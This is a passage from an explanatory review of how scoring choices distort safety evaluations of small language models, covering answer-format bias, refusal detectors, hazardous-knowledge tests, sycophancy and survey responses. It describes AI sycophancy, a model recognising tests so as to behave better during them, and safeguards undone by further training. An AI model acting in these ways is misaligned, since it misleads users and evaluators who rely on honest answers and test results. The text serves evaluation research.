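One real model comes close to the first two rows. Abbas and colleagues scored eight instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in both formats on the same questions. In one of their tests, HaluEval, a model chooses between a correct answer and a hallucinated one, and the published version always lists the correct answer first. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the models.

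| Model | Letter, correct answer first | Letter, correct answer second | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 97.5 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 18.8 | 80.2 | 54.5 |

With the options in their published order, SmolLM2-135M seems to avoid hallucinated answers almost entirely, while TinyLlama-1.1B seems to favor them. Both models score about 49%, or chance, when averaged over the two orders. Guessing on the 2,000 questions would usually give between 48% and 52%, so the cloze scores don't show much hidden knowledge here either.

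The cloze and letter formats also give different results on social bias. BBQ describes people from different social groups and asks a question about them. In its ambiguous items, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown" on 0.6% of these items by cloze and on 47.8% by letter, where random choice among three options would give 33%. The 0.6% is poor evidence of prejudice, because cloze scoring doesn't show the model the option "unknown" and favours more ordinary answers, such as a person. It also doesn't measure whether the people the model chose matched a stereotype.

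On ARC-Easy, which Abbas and colleagues included as a control, four models scored higher by letter than by cloze: both Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B. Three others, the two smallest SmolLM2 models and TinyLlama-1.1B, scored at chance by letter. The researchers counted each letter's probability both with and without a leading space, so a mismatch between those tokens can't explain their chance-level scores.

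### How a scoring choice reverses a conclusion

Developers often compress small models to 4 bits per weight to save memory, and run the same safety tests before and after. Abbas and colleagues describe the measured change as the true change plus any change in measurement error. Error that stays the same can make a real effect look smaller, but only error that changes with compression can create a false effect or reverse the direction of a real one.

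The effect of 4-bit compression on SmolLM2-1.7B's HaluEval accuracy shows how much this matters:

| Scoring method | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Cloze, per token | +9.8 |
| Cloze, raw | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Letter, correct answer first | −13.6 |
| Letter, average of both orders | −7.3 |

Depending on the method, an evaluator could report that compression made the model better at rejecting hallucinations, made it worse or had no clear effect. The two letter-based results imply a loss of about 1.0 point when the correct answer came second. Compression therefore made the model choose the first option about 6 points less often, which lowered its score in the published order and raised it in the reverse order. The remaining loss of 7.3 points doesn't depend on position.

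Compression to 4 bits significantly changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option. The rate rose in five models and fell in three. The largest change on any one test was a rise of 59.5 points, for SmolLM2-360M on ARC-Easy.

Something besides position preference must separate the letter and cloze formats, because their results still disagreed after Abbas and colleagues balanced the positions. They rescored three of the tests in every *cyclic order*. Four options in the order 1234 also appear as 2341, 3412 and 4123, so each option occupies each position once. Across 64 measured effects of compression, the correlation between the balanced letter results and the cloze results was only 0.13. With the simpler average of two orders it was 0.10, although it could have reached about 0.77 if random noise were the only thing lowering it. Cloze scores also depend on how ordinary an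 answer's wording is, and compression may change a model's ability to recognize ordinary text differently from its ability to compare a list of options.

Abbas and colleagues recommend using cloze scoring for small models and counting an effect as established only if it holds under several normalisation rules. Their results support using several rules, since ten effects of compression on accuracy were significant under the per-token rule, but only one of them was also significant, in the same direction, under both the raw rule and PMI. It is less clear that cloze scoring should take priority for the four models that did better with letter scoring on ARC-Easy. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, there were no significant effects in 48 comparisons under any cloze rule, but there were 10 in 32 under letter scoring. The correct answer always comes first in that test too, and Abbas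 and colleagues attribute most of the 10 effects to changes in position preference.

### Counting refusals

Other safety tests let a model write a reply to a harmful request and then check whether it refused. Abbas and colleagues used the 520 requests in AdvBench and began with a common kind of detector, which searches the first 200 characters of a reply for 30 phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". They compared its results with the judgements of two people, who read 90 AdvBench replies and 10 replies to safe requests.

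The keyword list found only 33.3% of the refusals in the AdvBench replies. This is lower than its usual rate, because the researchers deliberately included 20 replies they knew the list would miss. In some, the model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the list contained only straight ones. In the others, the refusal came after a long introduction. The list found 60.0% of the other refusals. A corrected version, which converts the apostrophes and searches the whole reply, found 80.0% of the refusals in the full sample.

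A missed refusal makes a model look more harmful. The detector also mistakes some compliant replies for refusals, such as when a model writes "I'm sorry to hear that" and then complies. About a third of the replies that the original list marked as refusals were not refusals. It also counted an empty reply as a refusal, so a model that wrote nothing would look perfectly safe.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Before the two readers settled their disagreements, Cohen's kappa was 0.380 for the four categories and 0.425 for refusal against everything else, whereas readers in Molfese and colleagues' study agreed almost perfectly on multiple-choice answers. Small models write many replies that neither clearly refuse nor clearly help, which may explain part of the disagreement.

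Abbas and colleagues used the labels to estimate how often the models had refused and how often they had given harmful replies. They sorted all the AdvBench replies into four groups by the results of the corrected keyword list and a harm classifier. Within each group, they applied the shares of refusals and harmful replies that people had found in the sample. The table gives the combined results for all eight models, in per cent.

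| Measure | Before compression | At 4 bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, corrected keyword list | 58.0 | 53.3 | −4.7 |
| Refusals, estimated from human labels | 63.6 | 60.0 | −3.6 |
| Harmful replies, estimated from human labels | 28.0 | 30.6 | +2.6 |

Counting every reply without a detected refusal as harmful would have put the harmful share before compression at 42%, about 1.5 times the estimate from human labels. The loss from compression would also have looked larger, at 4.7 points instead of 2.6. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, because the estimate assumes that compression doesn't change the share of harmful replies within each group, and the human sample is too small to confirm that.

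A model can refuse more often without becoming safer. Abbas and colleagues used a second classifier to label replies to 250 safe requests from XSTest, a test of needless refusal. Before compression, the eight models refused 18.6% of these requests on average, ranging from 2.0% to 45.6%. Compressing Qwen2.5-0.5B to 4 bits raised its rate by 22.4 percentage points but hardly changed how often it refused harmful requests.

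### Replies that are neither harmful nor safe

Weak models often produce text that doesn't answer the request at all. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) examines how five safety and bias tests handle such text from 26 models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. Most of the tests use a larger model as a judge, which gives 0 for a harmful reply, 1 for a safe one and 0.5 for anything unclear. On HarmBench, a reply gets 0.5 if it neither complies with the harmful request nor explicitly refuses it.

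A model that writes only nonsense would therefore score 0.5 on HarmBench and look safer than one that understood every request, refused 40% and complied with the rest, which would score 0.4. Across 16 models that Shaik and colleagues checked with two judges, the main judge labelled 55% of HarmBench replies unclear, compared with only 6% on Simple Safety Tests, which uses short and obviously unsafe requests. Unclear verdicts were more common when replies were less fluent or strayed from the prompt, so the score partly measures how well a model writes.

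The rankings depend on how an evaluator treats these verdicts. Shaik and colleagues tried counting them as harmful, as safe or as something in between, and leaving them out. A model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench, but by less than one on Simple Safety Tests. On AirBench, a test based on regulations and company policies, GPT-2's two smallest versions scored as safer than its larger ones, perhaps partly because their writing was worse.

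Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying the average score by the share of clear verdicts. This stops a model from gaining credit for nonsense, but a model that writes only nonsense then scores 0, the same as a model that complies with every harmful request. Reporting the harmful, safe and unclear shares separately avoids both problems.

Single-token answers can fail in the same way. When Shaik and colleagues ran BBQ on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B, the model often began with a word such as "Okay" instead of a letter, so its accuracy was close to zero. Because low accuracy on BBQ counts as a sign of bias, the model looked extremely biased.

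### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Developers want low scores on hazardous-knowledge tests, so errors that hide a model's knowledge are more dangerous than errors that overstate it. WMDP-Bio, a widely used test, has 1,273 four-option questions about facts that are related to biological threats but not dangerous in themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that the test can also overstate knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right.

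They built two stricter versions. For the first, they gave three large models the options without the questions and removed the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868 lettered questions. The second is a cloze test that corrects for answer length and omits 197 questions that make sense only if the model can see all the options, leaving 1,076. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | All questions, letter | Shortcut-resistant, letter | Cloze |
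|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues' own 6.9B model | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

The 6.9-billion-parameter model and Gemma-3 4B score about the same on the cloze version, but Gemma leads by 9 points on the shortcut-resistant questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores higher than Tulu-3 8B on the shortcut-resistant questions but lower on the cloze version. The two versions contain different sets of questions, so format isn't the only possible cause. Still, an evaluator who ran only one version could misjudge which model knows more.

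The shortcut-resistant version still contains shortcuts, because it leaves out only the questions that all three large models guessed correctly. Their published scores imply that they would still get about 27%, 29% and 34% of the remaining 868 questions right without reading the question. A model can therefore score somewhat above 25% on this version without the knowledge the questions are meant to test. Some of the removed questions may also have been answerable from real knowledge, since a well-informed model can sometimes spot the one true statement in a list.

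The purpose of these tests was to check whether a model could be kept ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues trained versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model on data from which they had removed text about biological threats. The filtered models scored about 34% on the shortcut-resistant questions, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model, and about 25% by cloze. By themselves, these low scores could mean that filtering had also removed practice with exam questions. Several further results make that unlikely:

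- The researchers trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that matched their list of hazardous terms. Both gained about 2 points on the shortcut-resistant test, so the gap between them stayed at about 10.
- When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on lettered biology questions. They could therefore use the format when they had the information.
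- Even 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats did not easily restore the missing knowledge.

Together, these results are evidence that the filtered models lack much of the knowledge WMDP-Bio tests. They don't show that the models are safe to release to the public, because the open-book result also means a user could supply the missing facts.

The same study also tested *circuit breaking*, a safeguard that trains a model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal states. Circuit breaking lowered scores on the shortcut-resistant questions more than filtering did. But these models also failed when the answer was in the prompt, and further training on unrelated text quickly undid the protection. Their low scores therefore reflected suppressed knowledge, which looks the same as missing knowledge when only the letter answers are scored.

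### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to abandon a correct answer because a user disagrees. In a typical test, the evaluator asks a question, objects to the model's answer and counts how often the model gives in. Evaluators usually count only questions that the model first got right. A model that always answers A would be counted only on questions whose answer is A, and it would repeat A after every objection, so it would appear to know the answers and stand by them.

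The wording of the objection can shift the result in the opposite direction. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined SycEval, a test that had found more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. But at the two mildest levels of objection, only the early version named a particular answer. Gupta and colleagues added a late version that also named one, so they could separate the effect of timing from the effect of naming an answer. The table shows by how many percentage points each change altered the share of replies that matched the user's answer.

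| Model and task | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, written answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, written answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

With naming held constant, the early objection was less effective than the late one in three of the five cases, the reverse of SycEval's finding. Sycophancy may not explain all of the large effect of naming. If the user names no answer, a model can give in by switching to a different wrong option, which this measure would miss. On lettered questions, naming an answer also puts its letter into the prompt just before the model replies, and a model with weak symbol binding might repeat that letter and so look more sycophantic than it is.

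The instruction that makes answers easy to mark can change the result. Gupta and colleagues told two models to reply with a letter only, and put this instruction either in the original question or in the later objection. On the same 36 questions, moving it from the objection to the question raised the rate of giving in by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The two instructions were worded slightly differently, so position may not be the only cause, but a single fixed template would have favoured one model over the other.

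Qwen3-4B gave in 4.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 35.6% on free-response questions. The multiple-choice questions covered general knowledge and science, while the free-response questions covered mathematics and medicine, so these figures don't isolate the effect of format. They do show that a low rate on one kind of test is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures how much the log-odds of option letter B change when the prompt includes a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". This can detect pressure even when the answer stays the same. If a model strongly prefers A and the suggestion raises the probability of B from 0.01 to 0.10, the log-odds of B rise by 2.4, but a test that counts changed answers misses the effect because the answer is still A. A constant preference for A mostly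 cancels out of the difference. The paper interprets the change as a shift in the model's belief, but repeating a letter from the prompt would produce the same change. An evaluator could distinguish the two by having the user name the option's text instead of its letter.

Format affects larger models too. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five of them on matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Sycophancy results differed between formats by 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus. On BBQ, 94.3% of answers across the five models were safe in multiple-choice form, compared with 99.2% in open-ended form. A format gap on a safety test therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is too weak to answer with option letters.

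### Stated values

Surveys of a model's opinions have no right answers, so an evaluator can't use accuracy to detect a problem. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. All the models favoured some answer letters over others, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer favoured A especially strongly. Reversing the order of the two answers to the question about sex could change whether GPT-2 seemed to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

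*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that Phi-3-mini, which it lists at 3.5 billion parameters, instead favoured later options. Reversing the order of the answers therefore moved the model's average response by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is most of a step on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The paper suggests the model's small size as one reason.

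Averaging over both orders of the options removes the effect of a model's preference for a position but doesn't recover the model's real tendency. In a hypothetical two-option test of whether a model would do something harmful, the model answers according to its real tendency on 20% of the questions and chooses the first option on the rest.

| Real tendency to choose the harmful answer | Harmful answer first | Harmful answer second | Average |
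|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 18% | 58% |
| 10% | 82% | 2% | 42% |

Even the mostly harmless model looks dangerous when the harmful answer always comes first, and even the mostly harmful model looks fairly safe when that answer always comes second. The two models' averages are closer together than their real tendencies, and either model could be mistaken for one with mixed or moderate views.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders of the answer options in the census survey, the answers of base models of every size became almost evenly spread across the options. Failed symbol binding can't fully explain this, since some of these models handle lettered options well. The questions ask about matters such as health insurance and military service, on which a language model has no personal facts to report. The even spread makes comparisons between a model and different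 groups of people misleading, because the model seems to represent best whichever group's own answers are most evenly spread. The same pattern appeared in opinion surveys that earlier studies had used to measure whose values models reflect.

### Situational awareness

Tests of *situational awareness* measure what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is an AI and whether someone is testing it. A low score can seem reassuring, because a model that can't recognise a test can't deliberately behave better during one. Failed symbol binding also lowers the score, which makes the model look safer. A preference for the first option can raise the score instead. If the question is "Is this an evaluation?", "Yes" is listed first and the correct answer is rarely "No", a model that always chooses the first option will seem highly aware.

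*Safety Under Scaffolding* includes a related test of factual recall about AI. Its five larger models scored 1.0 point lower in open-ended form than in multiple-choice form, which was not a significant difference. On MMLU, the open-ended score was 9.2 points lower. The factual recall result gives little guidance for small models, which may have the facts about themselves and still fail to name the right letter. An evaluator can check for this with a copying task, such as stating in the prompt that the conversation is a test and then asking about it with the same list of options.

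### What a null result can support

A null result, such as a chance-level score or no measured harm, is evidence of safety only if the test could have detected the problem in that model. An evaluator can check this by producing the behaviour on purpose. For example, before concluding that a model isn't sycophantic, an evaluator can instruct it to agree with the user and see whether the measured rate rises. If it doesn't, the test can't detect sycophancy in that model. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model serves a similar purpose for hazardous knowledge, because it has the same design as the filtered models and scored clearly above chance on the same questions.

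Safety tests can miss the effects of compression when a small model already refuses almost none or almost all harmful requests. In Abbas and colleagues' tests, the uncompressed SmolLM2-135M refused only 4.8% of harmful requests and TinyLlama-1.1B only 1.2%. Compression could hardly have lowered those rates further, so the lack of a significant drop in TinyLlama's refusals doesn't show that compression is harmless. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8%, which would hide any improvement.

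A null result is also weaker when there are few questions. A model that never shows a behaviour on 36 independent questions could still show it on up to about 8% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Scoring only the most probable reply can also hide rare behaviour. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a model that gives in on 20% of sampled replies will appear never to give in if its most probable reply is to stand firm. They therefore sampled 20 replies per question.

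To claim that a change has no important effect, an evaluator needs more than a non-significant difference. They should choose in advance the largest effect that would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything bigger. Gupta and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B's written answers. Moving the format instruction changed the rate at which the model gave in by 0.7 points, and their test supported treating that difference as too small to matter.

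The conclusions that a valid null result supports also depend on why the behaviour is absent. A small model that answers harmful requests with nonsense gives no harmful help to someone who uses it unchanged. That finding doesn't carry over to a larger model from the same family, which may understand the requests and comply. Clear refusals from a model that still helps with similar safe requests are better evidence that its safety training has worked.
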